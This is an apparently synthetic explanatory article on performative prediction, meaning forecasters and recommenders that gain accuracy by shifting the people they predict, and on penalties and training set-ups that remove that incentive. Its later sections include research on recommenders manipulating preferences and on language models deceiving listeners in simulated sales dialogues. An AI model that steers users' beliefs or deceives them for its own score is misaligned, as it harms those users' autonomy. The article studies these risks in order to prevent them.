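# Training objectives that penalize or remove a predictor's incentive to shift its inputs

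## Why would a predictor gain from changing the people it predicts?

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcomes or the population it is about. This influence can help make a prediction true. A bank charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. A video platform puts a clip it expects a viewer to like at the top of the page, where the viewer is more likely to click on it. The influence can also help make a prediction false, as when a traffic service reports that a road is empty and drivers fill it.

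Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the subject to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the published number. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. Standard machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that models cannot change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption and introduced the terms the field now uses.

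If predictions change people, a predictor can lower its error either by predicting better or by making people easier to predict, and an ordinary measure of error doesn't distinguish between the two. To remove the gain from changing people, researchers have proposed penalties on the shift a predictor causes, training set-ups in which a learner never benefits from its own earlier effects, scoring on people the predictor did not influence, and competition between predictors. All of these proposals depend on some account of where the gain comes from.

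### What deployment does to the data

In ordinary supervised learning, a developer has a fixed distribution Q of cases z, each consisting of features x and an outcome y, and looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the expected loss, Risk(θ, Q). Perdomo and colleagues replace Q with a distribution map D, a function that gives the data distribution D(θ) that arises once model θ is deployed. The map does not specify how deployment changes the data. Loan applicants may rearrange their finances to please a credit model, schools may send tutors to pupils with a poor forecast, and viewers may click on what they see first. In the basic framework, deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution both times. This is a strong simplification for habits and beliefs, and later work has extended the framework to populations that respond to the whole history of deployed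 models.

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters θ now appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses news recommendation to illustrate two ways the data can shift. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's name for a change in a learner's input distribution caused by the learner's own outputs. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), which here means a change in who the users are. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate readers away, and if the extreme readers have more predictable tastes, the recommender's accuracy rises even though no individual reader has changed. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), or how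 a given user behaves. People who have seen a fabricated news story tend to find it more believable afterwards, and presumably take more interest in stories like it. The distribution map does not distinguish between the two kinds of shift. The people affected probably would, because a reader whose beliefs have moved may not know that anything has happened, unlike a reader who leaves.

Perdomo and colleagues define two possible goals for a developer when deploying a model changes the data. A model is performatively stable if it is best for the distribution it brings about, meaning that θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ. Retraining on fresh data then returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning that θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)). An optimal model never has higher performative risk than a stable one, and the two are generally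 different models. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they also differ in what it takes to verify them. A developer can certify a stable model by refitting on the data it has produced and checking whether any other model does better, but certifying an optimal model requires knowing how every other model would have changed the population.

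### A forecast of voter turnout

Suppose a forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1, the share of eligible citizens who will vote. Without any forecast, half of them would vote. With a forecast, turnout is

g(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p,

so that a high number brings people out and a low one keeps them at home. The forecaster's loss is the squared error (y − p)² averaged over citizens, where y is 1 for a citizen who votes and 0 for one who does not. Voters contribute g(1 − p)² and non-voters (1 − g)p², and the sum works out as

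PR(p) = 0.25 + 0.1p − 0.2p².

The stable forecast solves p = 0.25 + 0.6p, which gives 0.625. Once it is public, 62.5% of citizens vote, and the performative risk is 0.234. The optimal forecast is 1, which raises turnout to 85% and lowers the risk to 0.15.

The numbers and the direction of the effect in this example are invented. The example assumes only that people respond to forecasts. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments with a different kind of forecast, the probability that a candidate will win. The experiments found that such forecasts make people more certain of the result, confuse many of them, and lower turnout.

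Now let the forecaster start from the undisturbed figure of 0.5 and, after each election, publish the turnout just observed. The sequence runs 0.5, 0.55, 0.58, 0.598 and creeps up towards 0.625, closing 40% of the remaining gap each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles down like this. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε of the distribution map: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
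- The strong convexity γ of the loss, which is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward in the parameters.
- The smoothness β of the loss, which is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes with the data or the parameters.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. In the turnout example γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds.

Finding the optimum is harder. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, for a well-behaved class of distribution maps, these conditions guarantee a convex performative risk only when ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. When the risk is convex, a developer can find the best model by descending the risk curve from any starting point. The turnout example's value of 0.6 falls between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 1. Retraining therefore converges, but the risk curve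 is concave and its lowest point is at the end of the scale, at a forecast that no honest observer of the electorate would make.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk in a way that shows where the gain comes from. Let φ be the model in use at present, so that D(φ) is the present distribution. For any new model θ,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

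Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss that comes from people's response to the new model. Reducing it is steering, which lowers loss by moving the population to a distribution that is easier to predict. The equation is trivially true, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it shows that an objective based on performative risk rewards learning and steering equally.

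With the forecast-free electorate as the present distribution, the split comes out as follows.

| Forecast p | Turnout it produces | Loss on the undisturbed electorate (learning) | Change in loss from the response (steering) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.625 | 62.5% | 0.266 | −0.031 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.500 | −0.350 | 0.150 |

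A forecast of 0.5 best describes the undisturbed electorate, but it gains nothing from steering. A forecast of 1 describes that electorate as badly as the scale allows, yet it has a lower performative risk because it raises turnout to 85%, which makes citizens' behaviour less variable. At every forecast p, the performative risk equals g(1 − g) + (g − p)², where g is the resulting turnout. The first term is the variance in citizens' behaviour, and the second is the square of the forecaster's error. At 85% turnout the variance is 0.1275, about half of what it is at 50%. The forecaster's 15-point error adds only 0.0225, for a total risk of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

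This loss does not favour voting over staying at home. If the intercept of g is lowered from 0.25 to 0.15, the optimal forecast changes from 1 to 0. The forecaster then announces that nobody will vote, turnout falls to 15%, and the performative risk is again 0.15.

Steering can also be much milder. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts coin flips for two groups whose chances of heads are equally far above and below one half, and the predictions influence those chances. If the chances would otherwise be 60% and 40%, and each prediction moves the true chance further from one half by a quarter of the prediction's own distance from one half, the stable predictions are about 63% and 37%. The optimal predictions are 70% and 30%, which produce true chances of 65% and 35%. The optimal model exaggerates a real difference between the groups, which widens it.

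The size of the steering term depends on the baseline, which is the state or course of events against which one measures the shift. If the stable forecast is already in circulation and turnout is 62.5%, switching to a forecast of 1 gains 0.225 through steering instead of 0.35.

Whether a developer ends up with a model that steers people depends a good deal on how it chooses among models. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes ex-ante optimization, which fits a model to data already collected, from ex-post optimization, which chooses a model for its loss after deployment. A video platform that trains on last year's viewing logs is optimizing ex ante. If it also runs A/B tests on different groups of users and keeps the model with the lowest error, it is optimizing ex post. It will then tend to keep models that make viewers more predictable, if any candidates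 do, even if nobody at the company intended this. For instance, the platform might reward creators for making every video alike, so that audiences become easier to forecast, or recommend addictive material to viewers. Krueger and colleagues use the term "hidden incentive" for a gain from steering that the learner, as trained, never learns to use.

### How much there is to gain

A forecaster whom nobody reads cannot steer anyone. Hardt and colleagues turn this into a measure, performative power. Take a set U of participants, a set F of things the firm could do (typically, models it could deploy), and a way of measuring the distance between two data points. Let z(u) be participant u's data now and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the firm did f. Performative power is the largest average change the firm can bring about:

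P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

In the turnout example, suppose the data point records whether a citizen votes. Suppose also that a forecast that raises turnout doesn't stop anyone from voting, and that one that lowers turnout doesn't cause anyone to vote. The forecast with the largest effect is then 1, which changes the behaviour of 35% of citizens, so P is 0.35.

Performative power puts a ceiling on the gain from steering. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary supervised learning finds on data from some past deployment, and let L_z be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. Hardt and colleagues prove that

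PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L_z·P.

If a model stays the same while the population under it changes, its expected loss changes by at most L_z times the distance between the old population and the new one. Every population the firm can produce lies within P of the present one, so any two of them lie within 2P of each other. Evaluating θ_SL on the data it was trained on, instead of on the population it brings about, therefore changes its loss by at most 2·L_z·P. θ_SL is the best model on those data, so replacing it with θ_PO cannot lower the loss. Evaluating θ_PO on the population it brings about again changes the loss by at most 2·L_z·P. In total, θ_PO's loss can be at most 4·L_z·P lower than θ_SL's, with each model evaluated on the population it brings about. If P is zero, the firm can do no better than learn from the data it has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker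 in economics, which has to accept the market price, and a firm with high performative power to a price maker.

The bound can be very loose. In the turnout example, L_z is 1 and the bound allows a gain of 1.4, even though the squared error can never exceed 1. The actual gain from publishing 1 instead of 0.5 is 0.10. Low performative power is therefore good evidence that a predictor would gain little from steering, but high performative power is compatible with either a small or a large gain.

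Some firms have a lot of power to change the behavior they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down the page distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this with partly assumed figures for how shoppers reach price-comparison sites, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a competing site. Effects on clicks are relatively easy to measure because they are immediate and a browser extension can record them. It is much harder to establish how far a platform can shift tastes or beliefs over months. In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a firm has the most power when it can personalize its predictions, because it can then push each participant as far as that participant is willing to go. It has less power when participants have good alternatives to its service.

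### Why neither solution satisfies everyone

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy will choose the optimum, and in the turnout example many citizens might be pleased with the result. But the forecast that produces this result is wrong before the election and still wrong after it. Minimizing performative risk rewards steering people in whichever direction reduces the forecaster's error, so under a slightly different g the same objective would lead the forecaster to keep almost everyone from voting.

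The stable forecast at least comes true, and ordinary training practice tends to lead to stable models in more cases than the sensitivity condition suggests. A single stable model does not always exist. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most one half and 0 whenever it is higher, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Sharp thresholds like this arise in practice, for example when schools give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, address this problem by letting the developer pick at random among the models from successive rounds of training. They prove that this mixture approaches stability for any distribution map, as long as the training algorithm has no regret, meaning that its long-run average loss is no worse than that of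 the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent satisfies this condition for convex losses.

A stable model does not necessarily predict well, however. Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, by an arbitrarily large margin. The outcome z is always ε times the model's parameter θ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². At θ = 0 the outcome is also 0, and no other model has a lower loss on that outcome, so the model is stable. When ε exceeds γ/(2β), any move away from zero would change the outcome and reduce the loss, but this cannot be seen in data collected at θ = 0. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views confirmed and never learn how those views would fare outside.

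Calibration does not rule out such cases. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens on 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a developer can always find calibrated predictors efficiently, however people respond to them, and that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss a strong form of calibration implies stability. The paper then gives an example in which calibration is nearly worthless. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between one half and a value slightly above it passes, to within any chosen tolerance, every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast. Yet the performative risk is about 0.25, practically the highest attainable, and the forecasts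 explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasting 0 or 1 would have had a risk of 0.01. The example is artificial, but it shows that checking forecasts against outcomes cannot reveal that another forecast would have produced more predictable outcomes.

Whether that counts against the calibrated forecaster depends on whether forecasters should steer events, because the low-risk alternatives in the example work by making the outcome more certain. Those who think forecasters shouldn't do this will accept a risk of 0.25 as the result of real uncertainty. They should also have some reservations about stability, because the stable forecast in the turnout example brings 12.5% of citizens to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home.

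Steering also has a drawback for the developer. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model generalizes when its predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population, or both. It finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as predicted while its potential users do the opposite, so the developer's data make the model look more accurate than it is.

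### Forbidding, penalizing and removing the reason

People who object to steering may be asking for any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

Forbidding a shift rules out every model that moves the population, or that moves it beyond some limit. In the turnout example, the forecaster could then either make no forecast or give the only one that keeps turnout at 50%, which is about 41.7% and therefore eight points too low.

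To penalize a shift, the developer adds a term to the loss that grows with the inputs' distance from a baseline. The model may still cause the shift if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

Removing a model's incentive to shift the population means designing training or scoring so that the model does no better when the population changes. The population may still change. For example, a forecaster that gains nothing from higher turnout could still publish 0.625 because that is the figure that comes true.

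Krueger and colleagues stress that a behaviour can still occur incidentally after its incentive has been removed. They also warn against confusing the absence of an incentive to change people's preferences with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as sound arguments or new evidence, and an incentive to preserve preferences would give a system a reason to prevent such changes. A penalty can create that incentive if it measures change from people's preferences on some past date.

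Some shifts are desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that alerts drivers to an imminent collision. When it works, the driver brakes and the predicted collision does not happen. If the system were scored only on accuracy, each collision it prevented would count as an error, and a ban on shifts would forbid it from preventing collisions at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that school districts similarly predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those pupils and prove the predictions wrong. Krueger and colleagues distinguish good shifts from bad ones by whether they serve the designers' goal. The alert system was meant to reduce collisions, but a recommender built to predict what its existing readers like was not meant to change its readership. Applying this test requires knowing the designers' goal, which neither the loss function nor the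 distribution map contains.

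## How does a penalty on the induced shift work?

A developer who wants to penalize a shift adds a second term to the performative risk and minimizes the total:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) + λ · dist(D(θ), D₀).

D(θ) is again the distribution that model θ brings about, D₀ is the baseline distribution, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. At λ = 0, the objective is the ordinary performative risk. As λ grows, the best model approaches the one that leaves the population closest to the baseline, even if that model predicts badly.

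To use the formula, a developer needs to choose a baseline, a measure of distance and a value for λ. The developer also needs to estimate D(θ) for undeployed models, since the purpose is to avoid deploying the ones that shift people most. The turnout example already includes that estimate, which makes it useful for examining the other three choices first.

### The turnout forecast with a penalty

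Without a forecast, 50% of citizens vote. With a forecast p, turnout is g(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p. If the penalty is the squared distance from 50%, the forecaster minimizes

0.25 + 0.1p − 0.2p² + λ(g(p) − 0.5)².

For λ up to about 0.71, the penalty leaves the best forecast at 1. Above that, the best forecast is p = (0.3λ − 0.1)/(0.72λ − 0.4).

| λ | Forecast | Turnout | Forecast minus turnout | Performative risk |
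|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.71 | 1 | 85% | +15 points | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.795 | 72.7% | +6.8 points | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 62.5% | 0 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 53.8% | −5.8 points | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.426 | 50.6% | −7.9 points | 0.256 |
| no limit | 0.417 | 50% | −8.3 points | 0.257 |

At λ = 1 the forecaster publishes the stable forecast, the one that comes true. The reason lies in the split of the performative risk into the variance of citizens' behaviour, g(1 − g), and the squared error of the forecast, (g − p)². The variance equals 0.25 − (g − 0.5)², so the penalized objective is

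0.25 + (g − p)² + (λ − 1)(g − 0.5)².

When λ is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the forecaster's gain from making citizens less variable, so only the error remains in its objective. When λ is below 1, the forecaster still benefits from moving turnout away from 50%. When λ is above 1, the penalty for moving turnout exceeds the gain, and the forecaster starts to misreport in the other direction to keep turnout closer to 50%. At λ = 2 it publishes 48.1%, although 53.8% will vote, because a higher, more accurate forecast would raise turnout further.

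The right weight is 1 only because the undisturbed turnout is 50%, where the variance is highest. Suppose that 60% of citizens would have voted without a forecast and that they respond to forecasts as before. At λ = 1 the best forecast is still 100%, and the forecaster publishes the true figure only if λ is 5. If the undisturbed turnout is 62.5%, no finite weight is enough, though larger weights bring the forecast closer to 62.5%. A developer therefore needs to know both the baseline and the response curve to choose λ well. But a developer who knows the response curve could solve p = g(p) and publish the answer without needing a penalty.

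The measure of distance matters as much as the weight. With the earth mover's distance, the penalty is λ times the unsquared gap between turnout and 50%. The forecast stays at 1 until λ reaches about 0.31, then drops directly to 0.417, which holds turnout at 50%. The forecaster doesn't publish 0.625 at any weight. The gain from steering grows faster than the shift, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the forecaster does best by steering as far as possible or not at all.

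In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) analysed problems with the same structure, in which the outcome is yes or no, the loss is squared and the response is linear. They showed that the optimal forecast jumps to an extreme when the slope of the response is at least 0.5, as it is in the turnout example, where the slope is 0.6. With a smaller slope, the forecaster only exaggerates. For an event with an undisturbed chance of 62.5% and a slope of 0.3, their formulas give an optimal forecast of about 72%, which raises the true chance to about 65%.

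They also defined a "mean shift", the difference between the average outcome under the forecasts and the average outcome had nobody responded to them. They only measured this quantity, but a penalty would use it. In their model, whether such a penalty conflicts with honesty depends on how people respond. If a forecast makes an event more likely, the honest forecast causes no shift, and the penalty favours it. No forecast is both honest and free of influence when forecasting an event makes it less likely. For example, suppose a road would be clear on 60% of days if drivers ignored the forecasts, but more of them use it the more often the service calls it clear. Only a forecast of 40% keeps it clear on 60% of days. The turnout example has a conflict even though high forecasts raise turnout, because a forecast of 50% brings out 55% of citizens, compared with 50% when there is no forecast.

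### A limit instead of a price

A developer can also cap the shift. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) proposed this for AI systems that interact with a person over a long period. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do at each step. A system is admissible only if the gap at each step is no larger than a fixed maximum and the sum of the gaps over the whole period stays within a budget. The first condition is meant to rule out abrupt changes, and the second, large accumulated ones. The reference policy depends on the system's use. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor, since pupils are supposed to change.

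In the turnout example, a cap of 20 points leads the forecaster to publish 75%, and 70% of citizens vote. The forecaster uses the full 20 points because the cap doesn't reduce the gain from steering below that limit. Kanwal and Tran's formula can miss some shifts because it compares averages. A system that pushed a user equally hard in either of two opposite directions, with even odds, could leave the average unchanged and so stay within any budget. Their proposal is theoretical, and they don't specify which distance, reference policy or budget to use.

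### Estimating a shift that has not happened yet

A recommender system's developer has no response curve to work from. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a developer might estimate the response from records the platform already keeps, and then penalize the shift in training.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and each item of content as a vector x. An item's value to the user, which they equate with engagement, is the dot product x·uₜ, which is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. At each step the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one item. The slate also affects the user's preferences at the next step. The platform records slates and choices but never observes preferences.

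To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for any given preferences. In their experiments, the probability of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to the user. They argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because the standard algorithm for learning both a hidden state and its link to observed behaviour requires the hidden state to change linearly and have a known number of dimensions. Neither is plausible for people. Earlier work on preference shifts made the stronger assumption that the entire law by which preferences change is known.

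They then use the choice model to train a user model, a neural network that takes a history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses that distribution and the next slate to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded choices. The preferences are only an intermediate step in predicting choices.

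The developer can then use the network to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender before deploying it. Each run starts from a user's real history. In each round, the recommender produces a slate, the network samples a choice from it, and both are added to the history. Averaging over many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences.

Existing users have already used the platform's earlier recommenders, so a forecast that starts from today misses any effect those had on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a further network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another to simulate what would have happened from that starting point under a different recommender. Penalized training needs these networks because it compares each simulated user with the same user under a recommender the developer trusts.

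### The two safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they consider reasonably unproblematic and penalize departures from them, rather than defining which changes are harmful. The list is deliberately incomplete, so the penalty will also apply to some harmless changes.

The first safe shift is no shift, so the user keeps the initial preferences u₀. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, since people often change their minds without being manipulated. The second is the natural preference shift, which is how a user's preferences would change without the system. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in a user who could see and digest all the content there is, rather than a small and biased selection. No such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as an approximation. A user who sees random slates still sees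 only a fraction of the content, but nobody has chosen that fraction to serve an aim. Whether random recommendations are a good substitute for having no system is a question about baselines in general.

### From a distance to a weighted sum

For a recommender that leads to preferences uₜ and choices xₜ, the paper defines the distance from a safe path as

D(u, u^safe) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ^safe].

This compares the value of the chosen items under the preferences the user now has with their value under the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. The objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each of the two distances:

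Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(u, u₀) − ν₂D(u, u^nat),

where u^nat stands for the naturally shifted preferences. (The appendix prints the training algorithm with a plus sign before the distance, which would reward shifts, but the derivation uses a minus sign.) Writing out the distances and collecting terms gives

Σₜ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ^nat].

The penalized objective is a weighted sum of engagement as judged by the user's current, initial and naturally shifted preferences. In the experiments, ν₁ and ν₂ are each one third, so all three get the same weight. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to more than 1, engagement as judged by current preferences would count negatively, and the recommender would be rewarded for getting users to pick things they now dislike.

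The weighted sum shows why the penalty discourages steering. The recommender cannot alter u₀, which is in the past, or u^nat, which belongs to a hypothetical user of a random recommender. It can raise their two terms only by getting the user to choose items that suit those preferences. A user whose preferences have moved far from them will tend to choose other items, so steering tends to lower two of the three terms. The third term, current engagement, still rewards steering.

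D is not a true distance, because it can be negative, and it can be zero even when preferences have moved a long way. Both can happen in the paper's simulation, where preferences and items are directions on a circle and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. For example, suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270°.

| Item chosen | Value under current preferences (270°) | Value under initial preferences (130°) | Contribution to D |
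|---|---|---|---|
| At 270° | 1 | −0.77 | 1.77 |
| At 200° | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| At 130° | −0.77 | 1 | −1.77 |

The user's preferences have moved by 140° in every row. By getting the user to choose items halfway between the old and new preferences, a recommender can bring D to zero without moving the preferences back. It gets a bonus if the user chooses items that suit only the old preferences. D depends on how well the user's choices would have suited someone who had not been steered, which is related to the size of the shift but not the same.

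### What the simulations found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking an estimate of preferences requires knowing the true ones. They adapted the users from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, a user drifts towards preferences that would make the content they expect to see more enjoyable, but gives nine tenths of the weight to their current preferences. After each slate, users expect to see more of whatever dominated it.

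The users' preferences started out clustered around 130°. The designers also made users more decisive in two regions of the circle, one around 80° and a stronger one around 270°. Decisive users pick the items they like best more reliably, so engagement is higher in those regions. This gave the recommender an incentive to steer users toward them. According to the paper, not every real setting will create such an incentive.

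The data set had 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training the user model and 2,500 for checking it. Half of the trajectories came from a recommender that showed a randomly chosen type of content at each step, and the other half came from one that mostly showed the full range of content. The new recommenders could choose among six kinds of slate. Carroll and colleagues trained some of them to be myopic, counting only the immediate engagement from each slate, and others over a long horizon, counting later engagement too.

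The table gives the total over a trajectory, averaged over 1,000 simulated users and calculated with their true preferences. The recommenders in the first four rows trained directly on those users, and those in the last two rows trained on the learned user model.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
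| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalty, learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement and the most steering. It moved users away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region, where their choices had no value to them by the standard of their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Random recommendations let users drift towards the opposite region.

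The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a 30% fall, which the paper calls slight but few companies would. The penalized recommender's choices were worth more under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under the ones they actually had (5.28), so its distance from the initial preferences was about −0.9. The trained recommender therefore received the bonus for negative distances in practice, not just in theory.

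The test is partly circular because the sum in the last column is the objective on which the penalized recommenders trained, with the same equal weights. A higher sum therefore mainly shows that the training algorithm worked. It is also unsurprising that the unpenalized recommender scores badly on a measure it never trained on. Plots of the users' preferences over time are better evidence, and in them the penalized long-horizon recommender left users visibly closer to both safe paths. A stronger test would have scored the recommenders on a measure not used in training, such as the angle between each user's final preferences and the natural ones.

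The results with the learned user model are less circular, because the recommenders trained on the model but were scored on the true simulated users. The penalty raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52, almost as high as with direct training. So a recommender can learn to avoid steering users without experimenting on them, at least when they behave as regularly as these did. The model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly. How much such errors matter depends on how hard a system optimizes against the model.

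### Penalties on opinions and beliefs

More recent work gives the penalty a firmer mathematical basis but assumes away the estimation problem. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) treats a recommender as a controller acting on a network of users who hold opinions on several topics. Each user's opinion responds to neighbours' opinions, the user's own inner beliefs, the user's views on related topics and the recommendations. The baseline is the opinions the network would settle on without control by the recommender.

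The recommender's loss at each moment falls with engagement, measured by how well the user's opinion and the recommendation agree. It rises with the squared deviation of opinions from the baseline, the extremity of opinions, the strength of the recommendations, and differences between what neighbouring users see. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' measure, the squared deviation is never negative and is zero only at the baseline.

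They then derive how strong the penalties must be. For one user with opinion x and a recommendation u, the part of the cost that dominates when opinions are extreme is

(d + m)x² − e·x·u + c·u²,

with weights d on deviation from the baseline, m on extremity, e on engagement and c on the strength of the recommendation. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = ex/(2c). Putting this back into the formula leaves (d + m − e²/(4c))x². If the bracket is positive, extreme opinions are costly to the recommender. If it is negative, the recommender does better the more extreme the user becomes. The penalties therefore have to satisfy

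d + m > e²/(4c).

Mariano and Frasca prove the corresponding condition for whole networks, using the smallest penalty weights and the largest engagement weight among all users. Because the engagement weight is squared in this condition, a platform that doubles the weight has to quadruple d + m to keep satisfying the condition.

They also construct examples in which the condition fails. In one, an optimal recommender exists, but the user's opinions grow without limit under it. In another, no recommender is optimal, because for each one there is another that does slightly better. In a third, the penalties exactly offset the reward for engagement, so the objective no longer depends on how extreme the opinions are, and the opinions again grow without limit. Adding a penalty to an engagement objective therefore does not always prevent runaway steering, even when the penalty is a proper distance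 from a known baseline.

The penalty on extremity creates its own incentive to shift users' opinions, because it is smallest when everyone is neutral, whatever they would have thought without the recommender. If the penalties on extremity and on deviation from the baseline have equal weight and nothing else counts, the total penalty is smallest when a user's opinion is halfway between neutral and their baseline opinion. A platform might want to make its users' opinions more moderate in this way, but it would then be steering them deliberately.

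The conditions hold when the recommender observes every opinion exactly and knows how opinions change, and when the network stays fixed. Mariano and Frasca call these limitations and expect that a real platform would have to estimate the missing quantities from sparse and noisy data. Carroll and colleagues had worked on that estimation problem, but without any guarantee about the result. Later papers extend the control approach. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) includes a penalty on the gap between a recommended stance and the user's current opinion, and *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines how much performance a recommender loses when it may respond only to local information.

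All of these penalties apply to a shift whatever caused it, which is a problem when the shift comes from accurate information. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) compares several measures of deception in simulated conversations, such as one between a seller and a prospective buyer of a house. One measure adds up how much the listener's beliefs change after each statement. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the house has a garage. If the buyer believes the seller, that estimate moves by 50 percentage points whether the seller truthfully says there is no garage or falsely says there is one. A penalty on this measure would therefore discourage the seller from informing the buyer as much as from deceiving them.

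Their alternative, belief misalignment, measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts. It agreed with human judgments of deception better than the other measures they tested. Using it as a training signal over whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Language models played the listener and judged the conversations, so the figure does not show how human beliefs would have changed. The approach compares the listener's beliefs with the truth instead of with their earlier beliefs. That works for beliefs about the features of a house, but not for a person's taste in films, because no fact determines which films they ought to like.

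### Why ordinary regularization is something else

Machine learning developers have long added penalties to their loss functions for other reasons. The most common is ridge regularization, which keeps a model from relying too heavily on any one feature by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared model parameters. A penalty on the induced shift has the same form, a weight times a quantity to be kept small, but the ridge penalty has no term for the population.

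Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, showed that ridge regularization can recover some of the accuracy lost to a performative shift. They study a developer who repeatedly retrains a linear model on data that the previous model has influenced. They evaluate the final model on the distribution that would exist if the model had no effect, so making people easier to predict doesn't improve its score.

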